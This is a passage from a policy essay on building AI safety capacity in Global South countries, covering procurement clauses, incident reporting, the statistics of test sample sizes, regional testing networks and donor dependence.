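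The IAEA example shows that one organisation can provide technology and safety together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference in Beijing, also presents the agency's combination of inspections and technical help as a lesson for AI. But neither work compares countries whose nuclear help came with safety standards to countries whose help came without them, so the example can't show that the standards led anyone to use more nuclear technology.

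The evidence on trust comes mainly from M-PESA, the service that lets Kenyans send money by mobile phone. Wiaterek and colleagues say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users and led to widespread adoption. That's plausible, but Safaricom, the company behind M-PESA, already had most of Kenya's mobile customers and could recruit shopkeepers across the country as agents. The usual alternatives, such as giving cash to a bus driver, were slow or risky.

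M-PESA also supports the other side of the argument. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom launch it in 2007 and wrote detailed rules for such services only years later. But the bank did require Safaricom to keep customers' money in a trust account, separate from the company's own. This simple safeguard against the worst failure may be a better lesson for AI than the general claim about trust.

Wiaterek and Perlo also cite studies that link trust to the use of mobile banking and other financial technology. Such studies are usually surveys of how much people trust a service and whether they use it or intend to. People may use a service because they trust it, or come to trust it because they have used it without trouble. The answers also don't show whether the service is safe, since good advertising can lead people to trust an unsafe one.

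Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say that public trust in AI is already high in what they call the Global Majority. If so, distrust is not what keeps people there from using AI, and safety work can't raise adoption much by building trust. Testing is still worthwhile when people trust a tool that often fails, because it can prevent harm. The argument that safety work raises adoption is more convincing for countries where a scandal has already made people wary.

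Their economic figures also need care. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's economies produced well over $2 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion is less than 0.2 percent. They also cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. That is a strong argument for cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that testing chatbots pays for itself.

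So the case studies don't show that safety causes adoption. A ministry could find out whether it does by introducing a locally tested health chatbot in stages and comparing use in the clinics that have it with use in the clinics still waiting for it.

Wiaterek and Perlo would fund tests of how safe models are in local languages, tools that suit local cultures, and better measures of AI's effect on informal work. They also want regional bodies such as the African AI Council to pool scientists. These are sensible choices even if they turn out to have little effect on adoption. The main objection is that testers sometimes find that nobody should use a product, and managers who must show rising adoption to keep their programme's budget have a reason to play down that finding.

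### Safety makes a country less dependent on its suppliers

A government that can't test the AI systems it buys has to rely on the seller's claims about them. Justin Nsengiyumva, Rwanda's prime minister, made a version of this argument when he told countries not to simply trust systems developed elsewhere. Two scholars at China Agricultural University develop it in *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times on what Global South countries need from AI governance.

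Digital services have spread quickly in these countries, while regulators, data systems and trained staff have lagged behind, so the two scholars don't think backward technology is the main problem. They argue that a government that buys AI must also be able to manage data, understand algorithms, assess risks and explain who is responsible. For example, a farming system trained mainly on data from large farms may not recognise a smallholder's crops and soil. An agriculture ministry with its own testers could discover this before paying for a national contract.

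Under this framing, capacity-building funds would pay for testers, local test questions, and officials who can write contracts that require suppliers to fix faults. People can support it without believing that safety increases adoption or that advanced AI is dangerous. It even appeals to governments that suspect Western talk of safety is meant to hold them back, since a government that distrusts foreign companies has more reason to check their products.

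A country seeking independence in AI can focus too much on owning infrastructure. In excerpts from an interview in China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026), the Chinese scholars Xu Xiujun and Jiang Tianjiao warn that governments that don't understand how to apply and regulate AI risk long-term dependence on foreign suppliers. But their remedies give priority to power, networks and computing centres. A national computing centre still needs imported chips, and a government can own one without employing anybody who knows how to test a medical chatbot.

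A government may also exchange one dependence for another. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Testers in Lusaka would need to check Chinese models as carefully as American ones, which will be awkward if a Chinese supplier trained the testers.

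Making a state more independent also doesn't protect citizens from that state. For example, an interior ministry could test a facial recognition system thoroughly, find that it works very well, and use it to follow journalists.

### Safety includes the harms people already meet

UNDP would start from everyday problems. UNDP's *Closing the AI equity gap* (2025) is about "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for the rules that companies use to manage risks on their services and the systems that enforce them. Companies usually write these rules themselves and consult few people in developing countries. UNDP describes three results:

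- A payment company classes a region as high-risk and holds a trader's money, so she can't pay her staff or her rent.
- A business waits a long time to appear on Google Maps because the company's reviewers can't easily check new addresses or read documents in the local language.
- An automatic filter blocks a seller on an online marketplace, and he can appeal only in English or through poor translation software.

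Here people are harmed by safety measures designed for somebody else, whereas most critics complain that imported AI has too little protection for people in poorer countries. UNDP expects AI to make the problem worse, because early users in rich countries decide which answers count as unacceptable and later users elsewhere have no way to appeal. UNDP overstates the mechanism when it says that AI systems simply suppress whatever users report, since developers weigh such reports alongside a lot of other evidence. But its broader point about whose preferences come first is reasonable.

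UNDP wants appeals that work in local languages, risk rules based on local data, and help for start-ups in developing countries that have to deal with these issues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which came out of a workshop at Oxford, makes a related proposal. It recommends that experts from these countries lead a review of AI systems already in use, covering benefits as well as harms such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label data. The review would address the missing records that Chinasa Okolo complained about.

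Critics say this framing makes "safety" cover everything. If a late map listing is a safety problem, it's hard to say which complaints about technology are not, and a government could spend its whole safety budget without considering cyberattacks. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from an Indian defence research institute, accepts as fair a similar criticism of the Seoul AI summit, that adding innovation and inclusion diluted the focus on safety.

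It would help to limit what counts as AI safety. Perhaps a harm should count only if an AI system contributes to it and somebody could reduce it by testing, changing or stopping that system. An automated hold on a trader's money and a chatbot that misreads the symptoms of labour would then both count. Low pay for data labellers would not. It is a serious wrong, but one for labour law, since model testing can't address it. People will disagree about some cases, but the rule would still cover most of the local harms that matter to critics of the frontier agenda.

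### Access comes first

China has made the most influential case for putting access first. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to MP-IDSA. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). On this reasoning, worrying mainly about AI's dangers neglects the people it hasn't reached.

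The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as resolution 78/311, contains very little about safety. It calls on richer countries to provide training, technical assistance, technology transfer, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. The training could cover safety, but the resolution doesn't call for that. It uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" several times to describe AI systems, and mentions "evaluation" and "testing" once, in a list of the stages of a system's life.

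Only two of the 15 numbered paragraphs in resolution 78/311 deal with risk in any substance. One includes minimising AI's risks among the aims of cooperation. The other encourages governments to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, to protect linguistic diversity in training data, and to act against algorithmic bias. In fairness to China, the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March, which 78/311 reaffirms, so countries may have seen the two as a pair.

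China has since said more about safety in its plans. In September 2024 it published an action plan with five areas of cooperation, including security governance, according to Global Times. *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), a commentary on that plan, calls safety and governance "vital components" of capacity building, which is close to the idea that safety capacity is part of AI capacity.

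The 2025 plan is the most useful. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points, and three of them contain practical safety work:

- Governments should regularly assess the safety of AI that they use in services such as healthcare, education and transport.
- Countries should build systems for testing AI risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies.
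- Leading AI countries should help developing ones, partly through "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would let one country accept another's test results.

Mutual recognition could save a small ministry in Malawi a lot of work on cyberattack tests, but the ministry would still have to do its own checks of a model's medical advice in Chichewa.

In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control,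 but none of the three promises mentions testing AI systems. The weather system may save many lives, but it does not address the risks of AI itself.

The specialists at DigiChina disagree about how much the safety passage means. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular, but doubts that it shows concern about misaligned systems. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a real shift, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks. She is unsure whether action will follow.

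On the day of the speech, China's planning agency issued another plan for cooperation. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, one of which is collaboration on AI safety governance. Others cover data, computing power, training and open-source sharing. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the plan as "unmistakably" the to-do list of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. A separate plan on AI ethics includes cooperation on risk management and on countries' capacity to govern AI, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

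China's proposals therefore now include a fair amount of safety on paper, but its numerical promises are about access. Using some of the training places for safety could change that at little cost. If the 5,000 places were spread evenly over about 130 low- and middle-income countries, each would get fewer than 40. If China used a tenth of them to teach people how to test AI systems, each country would get three or four testers, a useful start for a ministry that has none. Some of this may already be happening, since the World Internet Conference (2026) reports that China has hosted workshops on governance as well as on development and application.

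The objection to putting access first is that use can grow much faster than anyone's ability to notice failures. The Oxford proposals would expand access in a way that partly answers this objection. India would share datasets, models and computing power with other countries as public goods, as it did for digital payments, and set standards for safety and consent from the start. Countries would still need people to check whether a shared model met those standards in their own languages.

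### Ten million dollars, divided four ways

A hypothetical programme shows how much the framing matters. Suppose a donor offers a lower-middle-income country $10 million for AI over two years, and an advocate of each framing proposes how to divide it. The table gives their amounts in millions of dollars.

| Spending | Adoption | Independence | Local harms | Access first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and computing power | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
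| Training people to build and use AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Local-language data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing AI systems | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts and backup systems | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints, appeals and records of harm | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Publicity for tested products | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Of which safety capacity** | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The last row is the total for testing, contracts and backups, and complaint handling. Real advocates might move a million or two between rows, but the differences in emphasis would probably remain.

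Suppose the country buys a maternity chatbot that fails to recognise the local expression for waters breaking. Under the adoption budget, testers would probably find the mistake, and the ministry would want it fixed before advertising the service. If the supplier couldn't fix it, officials might be tempted to keep the chatbot because the programme's success depends on the number of users. Under the independence budget, the ministry could use its contract to demand a correction or leave the supplier. The local-harms budget has fewer testers, who might miss the mistake, but a midwife could report it, and the ministry would have a record if it happened again. The access-first budget would bring the chatbot to the most women but give the ministry the smallest chance of finding the mistake.

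An advocate of access can still include a serious amount of safety work and keep nine-tenths of the money for other things. The access-first programme's $1 million for testing would pay ten people $50,000 a year for two years. They could start with the most dangerous uses, so the first million would probably prevent more harm than the second or third.

Independence seems the best main reason to give for capacity building if the aim is to include safety. It justifies funding tests before a government commits to a system, and it doesn't rely on doubtful claims about adoption or on an agreed definition of safety. It doesn't help people harmed by their own government, so some funding should also go to complaints and appeals, preferably through a body that doesn't answer to the ministry using the system.

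### Relabelled aid and unwelcome conditions

Donors can take credit for safety work they don't pay for. In the access-first budget, a donor could describe the networks and computing power as "trusted infrastructure" and report $7 million of safety spending, although only $1 million would pay people to look for faults. Climate finance provides a precedent. In 2023 Reuters reported that Japan had counted a loan for a coal-fired power plant in Bangladesh as climate finance, and that Italy had counted help for a chain of chocolate shops in Asia.

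One way to check whether a budget item counts as safety spending is to ask who would find a failure because of it and what they could do about that failure. Computing power for a testing team would pass, but a general computing centre would not, however useful it may be. The broadest definitions of safety make it easiest to label general spending as safety, so the local-harms framing needs this check most.

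Donors can also make safety a condition of helping poor countries. People in many of these countries remember the 1980s and 1990s, when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank required governments to cut spending or sell state companies in return for loans. Conditions on AI would confirm the suspicion that safety talk serves rich countries. They may also achieve little, because a government can satisfy a donor by publishing a safety strategy that it never funds, and African governments already write far more AI policy than they carry out.

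Resolution 78/311 is meant to protect countries from this by calling for help that follows their own "needs, policies and priorities" and for technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. Chinese help may also come with conditions, even if unwritten. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

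Some conditions on assistance are reasonable. The IAEA requires countries to apply its safety standards to projects that it assists, and a donor that pays for a hospital chatbot can fairly ask for it to be tested in the patients' language first. Such conditions concern the project and protect the people who will use it. Requiring the recipient country to copy the EU's AI Act or sign a declaration on frontier models would be much harder to justify.

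For a condition to be fair, the donor should also provide the money to meet it. If a donor gives $10 million for networks alone and requires $1 million of testing, the ministry has to take that million from something else, perhaps teachers' pay. The capacity-first complaint that safety uses up scarce resources would then be correct because of the donor's own terms.

A donor that defines safety strictly to prevent relabelling also decides for the recipient which risks matter, but one that accepts any definition invites relabelling. To avoid both problems, the recipient could choose which harms to test for, the donor could pay for the testing, and both could publish the results. Bangladesh might test for scams that imitate relatives' voices and Malawi might test maternity advice, and outsiders could still see whether the testing had been done.

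## What can a country with few specialists do about AI safety?

A donor can pay for testing, but somebody in the country has to act on the results, and a health ministry may have only five people who understand AI. The country still has several options, the most expensive of which is a national AI safety institute. The staff figures in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Staff needed | Who has tried something like it |
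|---|---|---|
| Conditions in purchase contracts | A lawyer and a specialist for a few weeks | Amsterdam and Chile |
| Incident reporting | One or two people, with a specialist on call | Ghana, for cybercrime |
| Local-language tests | One specialist, plus nurses or teachers to mark answers | Kenya, and researchers in India |
| Shared regional testing | One contact in each country and a small team at the host | Southern African regulators, for medicines |
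| National institute | 20 or more | Britain, Japan, Singapore and others |

### Conditions in the purchase contract

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Speakers at the Delhi panel on African AI safety wanted purchasing rules to include safety benchmarks and audits, and thought that companies eager for African customers might accept them, according to Digital Watch. They also advised governments not to depend on one supplier and to keep an offline alternative. For a maternity chatbot, the conditions might be:

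- The ministry holds back a fifth of the price until the chatbot passes a test in the languages the ministry has named.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model.
- The supplier keeps conversation records, with names removed, and hands them over after a serious failure.
- The ministry can suspend the service without penalty while the supplier fixes a dangerous fault.
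- The ministry can publish its test results.

The drafting is quick, and the next contract can reuse most of it, but knowing what to ask for is harder. Philip Thigo told the panel that many governments think "AI is ChatGPT". An official who believes that probably won't ask which model a product runs on or who can change it.

Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms, which became the basis for model AI clauses in the EU. Chile's public purchasing agency has standard tender terms for data science and AI projects. Other governments can copy both for free. It's hard to say how much harm such clauses prevent, because nobody records the failures a ministry avoided by refusing to buy a product.

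Suppliers may refuse the terms, though less readily if several countries use the same clauses. A ministry can also turn a product down. Chinasa Okolo found that suppliers often sell African governments AI they don't need, so asking whether to buy at all may be the cheapest safety check available.

### Recording what goes wrong

Contracts cover only the systems that a ministry buys. The ministry also needs a way for people to report problems, so that it can learn about other systems and about faults that its tests missed. One person could run a phone line and a simple form, as long as a specialist can investigate the serious cases.

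A single good report can be very useful. If a midwife reports that a chatbot misunderstood a woman whose waters had broken, testers can try 50 versions of what she said that afternoon. They can then warn every clinic that uses the chatbot and send the evidence to the supplier.

Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant said at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in Delhi that strong institutions help rich countries learn quickly from failures, and that harm compounds where lessons come late. Digital Watch also reports that he promised Cognizant's laboratories in Bangalore and San Francisco would share open-source evaluation tools. The laboratories work mostly on incident reporting.

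Most African countries could build on services that already exist. Segun and colleagues note that the continent has computer incident response teams, which know how to receive a report and pass on a warning. Ghana's contact point for cybercrime shows that people will use such a service. But a report about a dangerous dose would have to go to the health ministry.

Shared reporting has a longer history in drug safety. Since 1968, countries have sent reports of suspected side effects to a World Health Organization programme, whose centre in Uppsala, Sweden, looks for patterns that no single country could see. African countries have sent only a small share of the reports, though, which suggests that setting up a database isn't enough to get people to use it. A sudden rise in reports may only mean that more nurses know about the system.

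### What 300 questions can show

Suppose the ministry with five specialists wants to test its chatbot before launch. Nurses write 300 questions in the local language like those patients ask. They mark the chatbot's answers and find none of them dangerous.

The result is reassuring, but the chatbot could still give many dangerous answers. If its true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance that 300 answers include none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of about 1 percent, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound. A chatbot that gave 1,000 dangerous answers in every 100,000 would still pass this test about one time in 20.

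When a test finds no dangerous answers, the upper bound on their rate is roughly three divided by the number of questions. With 3,000 questions, the bound falls to about 0.1 percent, or 100 dangerous answers in 100,000. The next table shows how often a bad chatbot would pass each test.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance that 300 questions find none | Chance that 3,000 questions find none |
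|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | Almost zero |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent | Almost zero |
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 97 percent | 74 percent |

If one nurse can write, ask and mark 30 questions a day, a 300-question test takes 10 working days and a 3,000-question test takes 100. The ministry also has to test each new version. If the supplier updates the model four times a year, the larger test would take 400 working days a year, equal to more than a third of the working time of the ministry's five specialists.

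Suppose that health ministries in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda and Congo use the same chatbot in Swahili. If each writes and marks 600 questions and they pool the results, each spends 20 days on every update instead of 100, and together they still get the 0.1 percent bound. Each can also use the other four countries' questions the next time it chooses a product.

Regional differences in Swahili limit the value of pooling. If the chatbot fails only on the Swahili spoken in eastern Congo, the other four countries' questions won't detect the fault, and Congo's own 600 questions can only put an upper bound of 0.5 percent on its rate. Ministries should therefore publish each country's results as well as the combined figure.

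A random sample is also a poor way to find a rare but deadly mistake. If one question in 1,000 is about waters breaking, there is a 74 percent chance that a random sample of 300 questions would include none about it. A midwife listing the 20 most dangerous misunderstandings would probably put it near the top. So the ministry needs a targeted list to find faults as well as a random sample to estimate how common they are. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because including the hardest phrases in the estimate would make the chatbot look worse than it is in ordinary use.

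AI safety testing doesn't take much software. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Reflections from AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists simpleAudit, a testing framework, among the open resources that anyone can use. Writing good test questions with the communities concerned is harder, but people have done it. At the Delhi launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft cited Samiksha, a project by Microsoft Research, the Indian data organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, which designed its tests around how people would use the system.

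### Sharing the work between countries

Regulators in southern Africa have shared this kind of work before. In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess new drugs together, under the name ZAZIBONA. The four started with the staff they had, without waiting for a continental agency. They divided up the applications and discussed the findings, but each country decided for itself whether to approve a drug. Other countries in the region later joined.

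African governments adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, but the agency didn't get its first director-general until 2025. A new African body for AI would probably face a similar delay, while AI models go out of date within months.

Of several proposals and projects, the most established is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes the Hub's main current work as a study of how AI harms women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and build a register of the harms they hear about. The study provides useful evidence about deployment risk,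 but it doesn't include testing chatbots for ministries.

The African Compute Initiative, also at the University of Cape Town, would give researchers shared computing power. In March 2026 the university announced that the initiative would build the largest cluster of graphics processors for AI research at any African higher education institution (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) describes the initiative's first workshop, held on 7 and 8 May, as a working session to help design the project, not a formal launch.

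The cluster would be most useful for testing models that anyone can download, because testers have to run those themselves. A ministry testing a hosted chatbot wouldn't need it. The university says researchers will use the machines to develop and train AI systems as well as test them, so testers would compete with other users for time. Reserving a small share, perhaps 5 percent, for safety testing would take little time from those users.

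An African AI safety institute is still a proposal. Segun and colleagues included it in a five-point plan in 2025, when no African country had a dedicated institute. The other four points were human rights protection, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. A small country would benefit soonest from the language tests, which universities could begin before anyone agreed on where to put the institute.

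The Africa AI Council could be a quicker route than building national AI governance. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggest that it first convene a temporary working group of existing African experts, who could also represent the continent in talks on AI safety. A permanent task force would then check that the models in use across Africa meet its safety standards. They prefer a regional body because the usual advice on building national AI governance assumes 12 to 24 months or more.

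Their plan is sensible, but it doesn't fit the Council's purpose very well. When they wrote, the Council had published no agenda, and they expected it to focus on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation. A task force that told member governments to stop using a popular product might not last long there. The task force would be safer publishing test results and letting each government decide, as the medicines regulators did.

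Southeast Asian governments agreed in 2025 to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its advantage over the African proposals is that Singapore already runs a safety institute and has led joint testing in several languages. ASEAN works by consensus and rarely binds its members, so the network is more likely to spread methods than to enforce rules. Singapore's methods and a set of test questions in Lao or Khmer would still greatly help a ministry in Laos or Cambodia that has neither. Rwanda has offered to host shared testing in Kigali for other African countries.

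### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The network that researchers launched at the Delhi summit doesn't depend on governments agreeing. Digital Futures Lab and four partners founded it, and it now has 15 member organisations. Urvashi Aneja, the Lab's founder, gave the reason at the launch on 20 February 2026: many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have safety institutes of their own in the near term. She announced five projects for the coming year:

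- tests of how well AI works in many languages, with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database, with the GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, with ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, starting with the effects of AI on jobs
- an evaluation of whether generative AI tools help doctors and other health workers

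Everything except the work on jobs would directly help the ministry with five specialists. Aneja wants the evaluations to be used in procurement, which she considers an important way for Global South countries to shape the market. Test results have more effect when a buyer can refuse to pay because of them.

The network's main public output since the launch has been a submission to the Geneva dialogue and the announcement of a report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), its May newsletter, says the submission asked for safety infrastructure suited to local conditions and for independent evaluation instead of reliance on companies' own reports. The *Global South AI Safety Report*, due before the Swiss summit in 2027, will cover how AI is spreading, what harm it does in particular places, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Thigo suggested such a report at the launch, and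 the network acted on the idea quickly. Finished tests and purchasing guidance would help a ministry more immediately.

### The UN's centres and its fund

The UN is building its own network of 27 centres for AI capacity building, though that number doesn't show whether any of them can test a chatbot. In Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, said that he also belonged to a UN network, whose members had been discussing which problems can only be solved across borders. Such problems would be a good focus for the 27 centres. For example, they could work together on tests in a language that several countries share, rather than on a programming course that each centre could run alone.

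The UN also wants a global fund of about $3 billion for AI capacity, which the Bridgetown summit promoted. No donor had been named by the time of that summit. If the full amount were raised and divided equally among about 130 low- and middle-income countries, each would get roughly $23 million. A government that spent 5 percent of its share on safety could pay 11 testers $50,000 a year for two years.

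Microsoft says it is on course to invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade, about 17 times the size of the UN fund. Crampton called this infrastructure essential for large-scale evaluation. Some of it may be, but marking answers in Hausa also takes people who know the language, and Microsoft will decide what the money pays for.

The table shows how much of all this already operates.

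| Body | What exists | What is still planned |
|---|---|---|
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Research on gendered harms since its launch in 2025 | Safety frameworks suited to African conditions |
| African Compute Initiative | Funding and a design workshop | The computing cluster |
| Africa AI Council | Endorsement in Kigali in 2025 | The working group and task force that researchers propose |
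| African AI safety institute | A proposal | Everything else |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | An agreement between governments | Shared testing |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | 15 members and a submission to the UN | Five projects and a report |
| UN capacity-building network | 27 centres | Testing, if the centres choose to do it |
| UN fund | A target of about $3 billion | The money |

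### When a national institute makes sense

A national AI safety institute is the most visible option, but usually the wrong place for a small country to start. Britain initially put £100 million into its effort, and its institute has more than 100 technical staff. If the country with five specialists moved all of them into an institute, it would have none left to write the health ministry's contracts.

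India's institute has a cheaper design, working as a hub while universities and research organisations do much of the work. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, compares existing and planned institutes, including those of India, Brazil and Kenya, to draw lessons for new ones. At the Delhi panel, Okolo said that African institutes would need a different design from NIST, the American standards agency, to suit local needs and values.

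Unlike a few specialists scattered across ministries, an institute gives other countries' institutes somebody to call. It can also keep specialists together, so that a tester isn't the only person in the building who understands the job. A country could get much of this from a unit of three or four people inside its data protection authority or standards bureau, provided they were new staff. It makes sense to expand the unit into an institute once several ministries are asking for more tests than it can run.

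### Many networks, few people and few funders

Ravindran complained in Delhi that there were too many initiatives. He listed a network in Africa, one in China that "none of us seem to have heard about", the UN's, and the one he was helping to launch. He said that unless they coordinated, each would look for its own "small piece of the pie", and he wondered how many the Gates Foundation would want to fund.

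The African Hub and the Global South Network are already each building a classification of gendered AI harms. The Global Center on AI Governance is involved in both projects, so they may be a single project, or may at least share their results. The Global Center has a team of 13, and it also produces the Global Index on Responsible AI and served as the secretariat of a network of African and Asian policymakers in 2025. Fewer people are therefore doing the work than the number of organisations suggests.

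When networks duplicate each other's work, a small ministry loses mostly time. If five networks each invite one of its specialists to two meetings a year, and each meeting takes a week with travel, that specialist spends ten weeks on meetings. The ministry would do better to choose one network that shares test questions and ask the others for their documents. Networks could help by using the same format for tests and incident reports, as Costa Rica proposed in Geneva.

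Dependence on donors is more serious because so much of the money comes through one programme. Britain and Canada fund the African Hub, the Global Index and the African Compute Initiative through AI4D, a £58 million programme. Britain announced in 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. If AI4D shrank, several parts of Africa's safety work would shrink at once. Supporters of the capacity-first argument could also ask whose priorities the programme serves, although its work on gendered harms and African languages does not simply copy the Bletchley agenda.

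Companies are involved as well. The Global Center's annual report lists Google as its partner for a project to build the capacity of African data protection authorities and write a policy paper on cloud computing. Google sells cloud services, and those authorities regulate the company. Cognizant's AI laboratory is a member of the Global South Network, and Kalika Bali, who co-chairs the network's safety report, is a Microsoft researcher. The UK government says it is paying £1 million towards a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org to find out which AI tools work in Africa and Asia, though independent research organisations will run the experiments.

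None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding, and Bali has openly criticized Western models. Testers also need the usage data and model access that companies hold. But a ministry can protect itself by accepting free access from a supplier while paying the testers itself or with a donor's money, and by agreeing in advance to publish the results whatever they are.

The last problem is that trained people leave. A tester who can find faults in a chatbot could earn far more at the company that made it, and a new regional institute might hire the best specialists from the ministries it was meant to help. A ministry can't match those salaries, so it should choose work that stays useful after the people who did it have left. If two of the five specialists resign, the contract clauses still bind the supplier, and the ministry still has the incident records and the 3,000 questions, with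 notes on what a safe answer looks like. Nurses can use these to mark the next version of the chatbot.
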